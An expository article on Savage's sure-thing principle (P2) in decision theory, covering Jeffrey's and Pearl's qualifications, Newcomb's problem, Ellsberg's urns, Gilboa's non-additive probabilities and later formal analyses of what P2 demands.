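| | Value if the Democrat wins | Value if the Republican wins | Democrat's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 20 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Don't buy | 10 | 90 | 0.3 |

Buying is better by 10 units whoever wins. But the expected value of buying is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36, while the expected value of not buying is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 90 = 66. The businessman would give up 30 units of expected value by following the informal principle.

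This table does not satisfy Savage's requirements. His theorem yields a single probability measure over states that applies to every act, but here the probability that the Democrat wins depends on what the businessman does. We can fix this by choosing states that describe how the election would turn out under each act. If we assume that buying could not make the Democrat lose, there are three such states.

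| | Democrat wins either way | Democrat wins only if he buys | Republican wins either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Buy | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Don't buy | 10 | 90 | 90 |

Buying has an expected value of 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36, as before, and not buying has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.2 × 90 = 66. But buying is no longer better in every case, because in the middle column it replaces a Republican mayor with a Democratic one and leaves the businessman 70 units worse off. If he ranks all acts on these states by expected value, he satisfies P2 and still declines to buy.

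The mayor example therefore refutes the informal principle as applied to badly chosen cases, but not P2, in which acts are functions of states. Savage's loose wording makes the mistake easy, because the phrase "knowing that B obtains" leaves out the requirement that the choice must not be able to affect B.

The repair requires the businessman to have probabilities for what would happen if he acted differently, and the original chances of 0.8 and 0.3 do not determine them. If the probability that the Democrat would win only if the businessman did *not* buy were 0.1, the others would have to be 0.2 for a win either way, 0.6 for a win only if the businessman bought, and 0.1 for a loss either way. These further probabilities do not affect the choice between buying and not buying, because each act's expected value depends only on the Democrat's overall chance of winning under that act. They could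 matter for other acts that Savage's theory requires the businessman to rank, such as a bet that pays only if the purchase would decide the election.

### Jeffrey's qualification

Jeffrey concluded that the sure-thing principle, the dominance principle and the strong independence axiom are acceptable if and only if suitably qualified. Pearl describes the qualification for the sure-thing principle as a restriction to cases where "states are independent of acts". Jeffrey took this to mean that the event B has the same probability given either act.

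This restriction makes the principle valid for anyone who ranks acts by expected value. Suppose B has probability p whichever act the person chooses. The expected value of f is then p times its value given B, plus (1 − p) times its value given not-B, and the expected value of g has the same weights. If f is at least as good as g in both cases, its expected value is at least as high. If a Democrat's chance of winning is 0.3 under both acts, the businessman's expected value is 76 for buying and 66 for not buying. If the chance is 0.8, the values are 36 and 26, so buying is still better by 10.

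The independence axiom, as stated in the previous section, already contains a similar safeguard. Both mixtures include the third lottery in the same proportion, so switching options cannot change the chance of playing that lottery.

Jeffrey's own decision theory can also handle the mayor example without new states. In that theory, acts, events and consequences are all propositions, and each has a probability and a desirability, or value. As Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Jeffrey treated the desirability of a proposition as a weighted average of the desirabilities of the different ways in which it can be true, with their probabilities as weights. For an act A and an event B, this gives

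value of A = P(B given A) × value of (A and B) + P(not-B given A) × value of (A and not-B).

This rule supports a version of the principle for propositions, which Jeffrey (2004) included in *Subjective Probability*: if A-and-B is at least as good as C, and A-and-not-B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The value of A is a weighted average of the values of A-and-B and A-and-not-B, so if neither of those is below the value of C, the value of A can't be either. This holds whatever the weights are, so no independence condition is needed.

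This version is more general, but its premises are harder to satisfy. Let A be "I buy" and let C be "I don't buy", which has a value of 66. Buying when the Democrat wins is worth only 20, so one premise fails and the principle does not support buying. The same premise fails even when the purchase has no effect on the election. If the Democrat's chance is 0.5 under both acts, buying is worth 60 and not buying is worth 50, but buying with a Democratic mayor is still worth only 20. Savage's businessman compared buying with not buying under the same winner, whereas Jeffrey's version compares buying under each winner with the overall value of not buying. It therefore often can't support the businessman's reasoning, even when that reasoning is sound.

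### Pearl's causal condition

Pearl calls Jeffrey's restriction "obviously an overkill" because it also excludes cases in which acts and events are merely correlated. In his view, the principle fails only when an act *causes* a change in the probability of B. Pearl credits the distinction to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Their paper *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) sets out a causal approach that uses claims about what would happen under each act, like those in the three-state table.

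Pearl expresses the condition in a notation he developed for causal reasoning. P(B | f) is the probability of B given that one finds f to have been done, and P(B | do(f)) is the probability of B if someone carries f out. His causal sure-thing principle is the informal principle restricted to events B for which

P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)).

The proof is the same as for Jeffrey's condition, since the averages for f and g again have the same weights. The two conditions differ only in which probabilities serve as the weights.

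Pearl's example of what Jeffrey excludes is a study in which some kinds of people are more likely than others to seek treatment. Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate from 40% to 50% among men and from 70% to 80% among women, but men make up 80% of those who seek it and 20% of those who do not. Then 56% of treated people recover, compared with 64% of untreated people. Anyone who took this difference to be the treatment's effect would reject a treatment that helps both sexes. But treating people does not change their sex, so Pearl's condition holds. In a population that is half men and half women, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 55% to 65%.

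Pearl's condition excludes acts that change the sizes of the groups, even if nobody in them becomes better off. He illustrates this with a joke attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. If two Oklahomans score 100 and 120 and two Californians score 80 and 90, the state averages are 110 and 85. When the Oklahoman with 100 moves, the averages rise to 120 and 90, but the average of all four people remains 97.5. Similarly, in medicine, when better detection moves people from the "healthy" group to the "ill" group, average life span can rise in both groups without any improvement in treatment.

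An evidential decision theorist, who like Jeffrey uses the probabilities of events given each act, can answer much of Pearl's charge. The relevant probabilities are the decider's own, not the frequencies in a study. A patient normally knows their own sex, so choosing the treatment gives them no evidence about it, and Jeffrey's condition holds. A doctor who decides whether to treat a randomly selected patient doesn't learn the patient's sex from that decision either. Where Jeffrey's condition fails, his theory still gives an answer, because one can calculate the averages directly. Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* presents this as an improvement on Savage, whose theory does not apply when states and acts are probabilistically dependent.

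The real disagreement is over cases in which a person's choice is evidence for something it doesn't cause, and the standard example is Newcomb's problem. A person may take or refuse $1,000. Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in their bank account if it predicted that they would refuse, and nothing if it predicted that they would take the $1,000. They think the predictor is 80% likely to have foreseen their choice, whichever it is. The prediction is already made, and taking the $1,000 makes them that much richer either way, so Pearl's principle recommends taking it. But Jeffrey's rule gives an average of $201,000 for taking it and $800,000 for refusing. Jeffrey's condition excludes this case, and an evidential theorist will think it should. Pearl's charge of overkill therefore succeeds only if a choice's value as evidence shouldn't count, which is what causal and evidential decision theorists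 dispute.

### Cases that overlap

The principle also requires that the cases do not overlap. Pearl credits this result to Aumann, Hart and Perry's *Conditioning and the Sure-Thing Principle* (2005), which analyzes conditional probability to resolve a puzzle about the principle.

For example, suppose somebody draws one of three cards, numbered 1 to 3, and offers a bet that pays $3 if it is card 2 and loses $2 otherwise. The bet has an expected loss of about 33 cents. Yet it has an expected gain of 50 cents given that the card is not 1, and the same gain given that it is not 3. At least one of these conditions must be true, so the bet may seem to be a sure thing, but this argument counts card 2, the only winning card, in both cases.

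Hearing an honest informant name a card that was not drawn does not necessarily make the bet acceptable. Suppose the informant always names card 1 or card 3, and tosses a coin to choose between them when card 2 was drawn. If the informant says "not card 3", the drawn card is twice as likely to be card 1 as card 2, because card 1 always produces that message and card 2 does so only half the time. The bet still has an expected loss of 33 cents, and the same is true after "not card 1". Unlike the two original conditions, the two messages form a partition, because exactly one of them occurs. Savage's own statement avoids this problem because B and not-B never overlap.

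Zaffalon and Miranda (2021), in *The Sure Thing*, ask what supports the principle, given that it is not a truth of logic. In causal settings, they derive it from coherence, a consistency requirement on preferences, and a causal independence condition. In other settings, they derive it from coherence over time and find that it coincides with conglomerability, the requirement that whatever is acceptable given each member of a partition is acceptable overall. Averaging guarantees conglomerability for a finite partition, but not for an infinite one unless the probabilities meet further conditions. Savage required probabilities to add up only over finitely many events, so his probabilities can violate conglomerability.

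### Gallow's conflict with stability

Even a principle restricted to causally independent events can conflict with other plausible requirements. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow considers a causal version close to P2. It applies when the choice has no causal influence on whether E obtains, and options A and B are equally rational supposing E does not obtain. A is then at least as rational as B if and only if A is at least as rational as B supposing E obtains.

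Orthodox causal decision theory satisfies this principle, but its recommendations can change as a person makes up their mind. In Gallow's example, a time traveler wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two generals has orders that will lead to the fire, and the traveler knows from history that the library burns. Expecting to stop the general on the left is therefore evidence that the general on the right has the orders, so the theory recommends stopping the one on the right. Once the traveler expects to do that, the theory recommends stopping the one on the left. Gallow objects that a permission that disappears whenever someone uses it is not a genuine permission.

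A stable theory, as Gallow defines it, ranks all the options using only the value of each option in each state and the probability of each state given each option. It ignores how likely the person thinks they are to choose each one. Gallow proves that no stable theory can satisfy the causal principle along with two further premises:

- An option is irrational if, for every other option, there is some number such that the first option always yields less than it and the other always yields more.
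- For a risk-neutral person, replacing uncertain payoffs with their expected values, given each choice, does not change the ranking.

The proof uses a decision like this one. A prize worth 1 unit is in box A or box B. With probability 0.2, it is in A regardless of any prediction. Otherwise, an infallible predictor has put it in the box that the person will not choose. If the 0.2 event happens, choosing A is more rational because A contains the prize. If it does not, the boxes are symmetrical, so choosing either is equally rational. Under the causal principle, choosing A must therefore be more rational overall.

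| | Expected value if the person chooses A | Expected value if the person chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0.2 | 1 |
| Box B | 0.8 | 0 |

We can now add an event in which both boxes contain the same amount, possible only if the person chooses A. The choice is evidence about this event but does not cause it, so under the causal principle the person may ignore the event. Adding it shrinks both numbers in the first column by the same factor and then adds the same amount to each. By adding and removing events like this, Gallow shows that we can multiply a column by any positive number, or add any number to it, without changing the ranking. Subtracting 0.2 from the first column and dividing by 0.6 turns it into 0 and 1. The table is then symmetrical, so the boxes must be equally rational choices, which contradicts the earlier result.

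Gallow extends the result to a weaker principle that applies only when A and B have the same outcome outside E. This requires a stronger premise, that removing an option of the hopeless kind described above never makes a rational option irrational. Orthodox causal theory violates that premise. Suppose door X loses $100 and door P gains $100, while door Q contains $101 if an infallible predictor foresaw the choice of X and nothing otherwise. According to the theory, someone who expects to choose X should choose Q, but if X were unavailable they should choose P.

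Jeffrey's restriction would block Gallow's proof, because the added events have different probabilities given different choices. Evidential decision theory, which Gallow counts as stable, satisfies the principle under that restriction. It ranks box A above box B, by 0.2 to 0, and does not allow the change to the first column that makes them equal. Stability therefore conflicts with the causal version of the principle, the kind Pearl prefers. This conflict does not arise in Savage's theory, where the probabilities of states never depend on the act.

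## How much P2 demands: Gilboa and the formal analyses, from 1987

Savage's theory gives a person a probability for every event, even one they know almost nothing about. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that seem sensible for someone with little information but that violate P2 and are inconsistent with any assignment of probabilities.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody will draw one ball, and each bet pays $1 or nothing.

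| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| on red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| on blue | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| on red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| on blue or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, because exactly 30 balls are red, while anywhere from 0 to 60 are blue. Many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow", which wins on exactly 60 balls, than on "red or yellow", which wins on anywhere from 30 to 90. The bets on red and blue both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. If both pay $1 on yellow instead, they become the bets on "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow", so under P2 anyone who prefers red to blue must also prefer "red or yellow" to "blue or yellow". No probabilities fit the usual choices either, because if red is more probable than blue, "red or yellow" must be more probable than "blue or yellow".

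Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, describe how the Israeli economist David Schmeidler came to the same problem by thinking about coins. Someone may judge heads and tails equally likely for a coin with a long record of fair tosses, and also for a coin that nobody has tested. They will be much more confident about the tested coin, and may prefer to bet on it. Under subjective expected utility they must be indifferent, since each bet has a one-half probability of winning. Savage knew about these differences in confidence and mentioned them in his book, but his theory gives them no role in choice.

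Gilboa (1987), in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*, built on Schmeidler's work and replaced P2 with a weaker axiom, which applies only to acts that never rank two states in opposite orders. Bets on red and on blue rank those two colours in opposite orders, so the axiom permits Ellsberg's choices. The resulting theory gives each event a weight, but the weight of a combined event need not equal the sum of its parts' weights. For example, Ellsberg's choices follow if red has a weight of 1/3, blue and yellow 1/6 each, "red or yellow" 1/2 and "blue or yellow" 2/3. To value an act with several payoffs, one starts with the lowest and adds each increase to the next payoff, multiplied by the weight of the event in which the person gets at least that next payoff.

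### The case for breaking P2

Gilboa's theory shows that a consistent alternative exists, but not that anyone should adopt it. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that breaking the axioms is sometimes more rational. They imagine a notice for a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites", from which a reader can't tell whether the subject is enzymes, ancient grammar or algebra. Savage's theory requires the reader to have a probability that all cydophines are abordites. Any number is logically permissible but arbitrary. Even one half, which may seem neutral, leaves open what probability to give to all semi-cydophines being abordites, or to cydophines being red.

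Suppose a health official must decide whether to add a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, at rates nobody knows. Gilboa and colleagues deny that it would be rational to invent probabilities and act on them as if they were known. In their view, rationality requires that beliefs be justified by evidence as well as that preferences be coherent. Savage's axioms require only coherence, so a person who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of them and remain certain whatever the medical evidence.

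These demands can conflict, as moral demands can. Someone may think it right to give money to a beggar and also think that equally poor people deserve equal help, yet be unable to help them all. In such cases, Gilboa and colleagues think one can only ask which choice is *more* rational. They think a person might give up either completeness or P2. A person who gives up completeness may, when they have no grounds for ranking some acts, leave them unranked and fall back on a default such as standard medical practice. Giving up P2 instead lets them rank every act by a cautious rule, such as judging each act by the worst expected result that any plausible probabilities would give it.

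They add that P2 is less compelling when the states are artificial, and illustrate this with Ellsberg's other problem. Urn I contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and urn II contains 100 balls, black or red in an unknown proportion. The person chooses an urn and a color to bet on, then draws one ball from that urn. Many people prefer either bet on urn I to either bet on urn II. These people can't be maximizing expected utility, because black and red can't both have a probability below one half in urn II. But showing that they violate P2 requires constructing states that each specify a draw from both urns.

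| Bet | Both black | I black, II red | I red, II black | Both red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black from urn I | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| red from urn I | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| black from urn II | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| red from urn II | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Black from urn I" and "red from urn II" both pay 1 in the second column and 0 in the third. Swapping these two payoffs in each bet turns the first into "black from urn II" and the second into "red from urn I". Under P2, anyone who prefers black from urn I to red from urn II must therefore prefer black from urn II to red from urn I, but people usually prefer red from urn I.

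The event in this argument is "the two balls differ in color". The bettor draws from only one urn, so never learns whether the event occurred, whereas anyone who sees the ball drawn from the 90-ball urn knows whether it is yellow. Savage's theory also requires the bettor to rank every function from states to payoffs. With three colors and two payoffs there are eight such functions, all easy to imagine as bets. With two urns there are 16, but the problem offers only four of them. With three urns there would be six available bets and 256 conceivable ones, and with four urns there would be eight and 65,536.

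The organizers could draw a ball from the other urn after settling the bet and show it to everyone. The event would then be observable, and it is hard to see why that should change anybody's preferences. But many real decisions involve events that nobody can make observable. Someone who starts a business in one industry never finds out how they would have done in another. The states used to defend P2 against Jeffrey's mayor example have the same defect. If the businessman buys the property and the Democrat wins, he will never know whether the Democrat would have won anyway. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that Savage's axioms may be reasonable for a small set of states that the problem itself supplies, but demand much more when somebody has constructed the states to cover everything that might matter.

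This argument about states does not excuse the usual choices in the 90-ball problem, because the states there are natural and the choices plainly violate P2. The case for violating P2 in that problem depends entirely on the demand for justified beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues say that P2 "appears eminently rational" and do not claim that violating it is faultless, but they hold that in some situations no choice is perfectly rational.

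### What it costs

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) took the opposite side in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, published in the same issue of *Economics and Philosophy*. They used Gilboa and Schmeidler's own test of rationality, under which a rational person does not regret a choice after hearing it analyzed. Ellsberg's choices may pass this test when people look only at the table of bets, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the choices fail once people see what the same preferences lead to when information arrives in stages.

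*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of the article, works out the cases. In one, adapted to the 90-ball urn, a person judges bets by their worst expected result and holds a ticket that pays $10 if the ball is red or yellow. For $1, they can buy an option to change their bet from red to blue if they learn after the draw that the ball is not yellow. Planning to change gives them a $10 bet on blue or yellow, which by their rule is worth $6.67, or $5.67 after the fee. The original ticket is worth only $3.33, so they buy the option.

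Suppose they then learn that the ball is not yellow. The chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of blue between 0 and 2/3. They judge by the worst case, so they keep their bet on red. They end up with the ticket they started with and $1 less, whatever the color of the ball.

The trouble does not depend on this rule. Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices plans to bet on red if yellow pays nothing, but on blue if yellow pays $10. If they learn the ball is not yellow, and what yellow would have paid no longer matters to them, they must abandon one of the two plans.

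A person who foresees the change of mind can avoid it by refusing the information. In the example, they would pay up to $3.33 not to hear whether the ball was yellow before committing to a bet. A defender can compare this to a smoker who throws away the cigarettes to avoid temptation. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that a smoker can't reason the craving away, but people can revise how they think about uncertainty if they find that it makes them pay to avoid information.

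The person could instead stick to the original plan, but then the prize on yellow would affect their choice even after they learn that the ball isn't yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein present this as sensitivity to sunk costs. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless the person spends some money in advance to raise its payoff to $10. If this costs $3, they will spend it and later bet on blue. If it costs $4, they won't, and will later bet on red. They face the same later choice in both cases, except for the money already spent. But "sunk cost" is a slightly unfair name for this, since the later bet depends on the prize on yellow, not on the expense. A defender of Ellsberg's choices already thinks that this prize matters before the draw, and may say that honoring a good plan is a reason to let it matter afterwards.

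Rachael Briggs made a similar charge in 2015 against the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. The theory allows people to give an act's worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities, and so permits Allais's choices. Briggs argued that people who give up the sure-thing principle can end up with dominated strategies, which do worse than some available alternative in every state, and that they lose a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. Buchak replied that this does not make them irrational, but conceded that it shows some drawbacks of the theory.

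Dominated outcomes are a serious problem, and harder to dismiss than P2's intuitive appeal. But they do not answer the whole case that Gilboa and colleagues make. Al-Najjar and Weinstein set aside theories with incomplete preferences, so their examples do not count against the proposal to give up completeness and keep P2. The examples also do not give the health official a justified probability.

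Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people make Ellsberg's choices out of a habit formed outside the laboratory. There, whoever offers a bet often knows more than the person who takes it, or can influence the odds, as when someone sells a used car. Avoiding bets with unknown odds is then sensible, and people carry the habit over to urns that nobody has rigged. Esponda and Vespa found that a change of wording halved violations of P2 in an Ellsberg problem, which fits the idea that many of these choices are mistakes, though over a quarter of their subjects still violated it.

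### Whether P2 says more than the businessman

Savage thought that hardly anyone would reject the businessman's reasoning. If P2 requires no more than that reasoning, people who make the choices Allais or Ellsberg described are rejecting something almost everyone accepts. Liu (2017) argues in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* that P2 is strictly stronger. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that P2 and dominance are equivalent, which seems to contradict Liu, but both results are correct because they use different definitions of preference "given E".

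Liu counts f as at least as good as g given E only if fEh ≽ gEh for *every* act h, that is, whatever the two acts share outside E. The informal principle then becomes: if f is at least as good as g given E, and also given not-E, then f ≽ g. P2 implies this, but Liu gives an example in which the principle holds and P2 fails. There are two consequences, a and b, and neither E nor not-E is null. Write each act as a pair, with its consequence on E first and its consequence off E second. The preferences are

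(a, a) ≻ (b, a) ~ (a, b) ≺ (b, b).

A traveler might have such preferences if a is a week by the sea, b is a week in the mountains, and they mainly want to know what to pack. If they get a off E, they want a on E, because (a, a) ≻ (b, a). If they get b off E, they want b on E, because (b, b) ≻ (a, b). This violates P2. It also means that neither consequence is at least as good as the other, in Liu's sense, given E or given not-E. At least one premise of the principle therefore fails for any two different acts, so the principle is never violated.

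Liu's version of the principle is so weak that it follows from transitivity alone. Savage's proof changes f into g one event at a time, and it needed P2 only to ensure that a preference given an event does not depend on what the acts share outside it. Liu's definition already ensures this. Liu suggests rebuilding Savage's theory on the informal principle, but under this definition the principle would add nothing to P1.

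Under Baccelli and Hartmann's condition, for any acts f, g and h and any partition of the states, if fEᵢh ≽ gEᵢh for every event Eᵢ in the partition, then f ≽ g. The premise has to hold for only one h, so it is easier to satisfy than Liu's, which makes the condition stronger. To derive P2, suppose that fEh ≽ gEh, and apply the condition to fEh′ and gEh′, using the partition into E and not-E and h as the fixed act. For E, the comparison is between fEh and gEh, which is the preference we assumed. For not-E, both acts become hEh′. The condition therefore gives fEh′ ≽ gEh′, as P2 requires.

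Liu's example violates this condition. Let f be (b, a), g be (a, a) and h be (b, b). On E, f and g become (b, b) and (a, b), and the traveler prefers (b, b). On not-E, both become (b, a). The condition therefore requires (b, a) to be at least as good as (a, a), but the traveler prefers (a, a).

The businessman's reasoning is closer to the stronger condition. He asks whether he would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and gets one answer without first asking what he would receive if the Democrat won. The traveler, asked the corresponding question about E, would have to say that it depends on what the acts yield outside E. If everyone has a definite preference given each event, one that ignores what the acts yield elsewhere, then the informal principle implies P2, because two acts that agree outside E differ only in what they yield on E, so their ranking must follow the preference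 given E. This assumption is what makes P2 demanding, and people who make Allais's or Ellsberg's choices can reject it while accepting that one should reason from a preference in each case to an overall preference.

Baccelli and Hartmann combine P2 with P3, the postulate about ranking consequences, into a single condition. Take any acts f, g and h and any partition. Suppose that for each event Eᵢ in the partition, either fEᵢh ≽ gEᵢh, or f and g each have a single consequence on Eᵢ and the consequence of f is at least as good as that of g. Then f ≽ g. If the consequence of f is also strictly better on some event that is not null, then f ≻ g.

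They illustrate the combined condition by adding an Independent candidate to the businessman's election. Buying has a better consequence than not buying if the Republican or the Independent wins, and a worse one if the Democrat wins. Suppose the businessman also prefers buying when he considers the Democrat and Independent cases together, with both acts replaced by some other venture h if the Republican wins. He should then buy. Neither P2 nor P3 alone would justify this, because he has compared consequences for the Republican case and the altered acts for the other two.

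Baccelli and Hartmann also divide P2 itself into two parts. The first applies when each of two acts has a single consequence on E. The person's preference between them must not depend on what they share outside E. P3 implies this part too, and the traveler violates it. The second part applies to conflicts, in which one act is better on part of E and the other on another part. How the person resolves the conflict must not depend on what the acts share outside E.

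People can make Ellsberg's or Allais's choices and still satisfy the first part. Choosing between red and blue means weighing a prize on one color against a prize on another. With Savage's tickets, it means weighing $500,000 on ticket 1 against an extra $2,000,000 on tickets 2 to 11. These people therefore disagree with Savage about trade-offs, which are the subject of the second part. Savage's theorem needs this second part, and Baccelli and Hartmann show that it can replace P2 there if the other postulates stay as they are.

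### The events for which P2 holds

A person may satisfy P2 for some events and not for others. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer called an event "ideal" if P2 holds both for acts that differ only inside it and for acts that differ only outside it. For someone who judges bets on the 90-ball urn by the worst case, "red" and "blue or yellow" are ideal. "Blue" is not, because the choice between a prize on red and a prize on yellow depends on whether blue also pays.

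Denti and Pomatto (2024), in *On the events satisfying the sure-thing principle*, prove that under fairly mild conditions the ideal events form a σ-algebra. That is, the complement of an ideal event is ideal, and if every event in a finite or infinite list is ideal, so is the event that at least one of them occurs. Gul and Pesendorfer (2014) and Grant, Liu and Yang (2024) had already proved this under slightly different assumptions. Denti and Pomatto assume that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that the person is not indifferent among all acts, and that an act at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. They also allow mixtures of consequences and require the independence axiom for acts that yield the same consequence in every state.

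The proof for "A and B" is simple. Suppose A and B are ideal, and two acts differ only where both obtain. P2 for A lets us replace what the acts share outside A, and P2 for B does the same outside B. Together these replacements cover everything outside the overlap. The proof for "A or B" is much harder, and infinite lists of events require continuity.

The theorem implies that an event can have a known probability without being ideal. Suppose an urn has 100 balls in four colors, of which exactly 50 are red or blue and exactly 50 are red or green. The number of red balls could be anything from 0 to 50. If "red or blue" and "red or green" were both ideal, "red" would be too, and so would every other event. Preferences then could not reflect any caution about the unknown numbers.

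A cautious bettor violates P2 for the event "red or blue". If green also pays, they prefer adding a prize on red to adding one on blue, because exactly 50 balls are red or green, while anywhere from 0 to 100 are blue or green. If white, the fourth color, pays instead of green, they prefer adding the prize on blue, because exactly 50 balls are blue or white.
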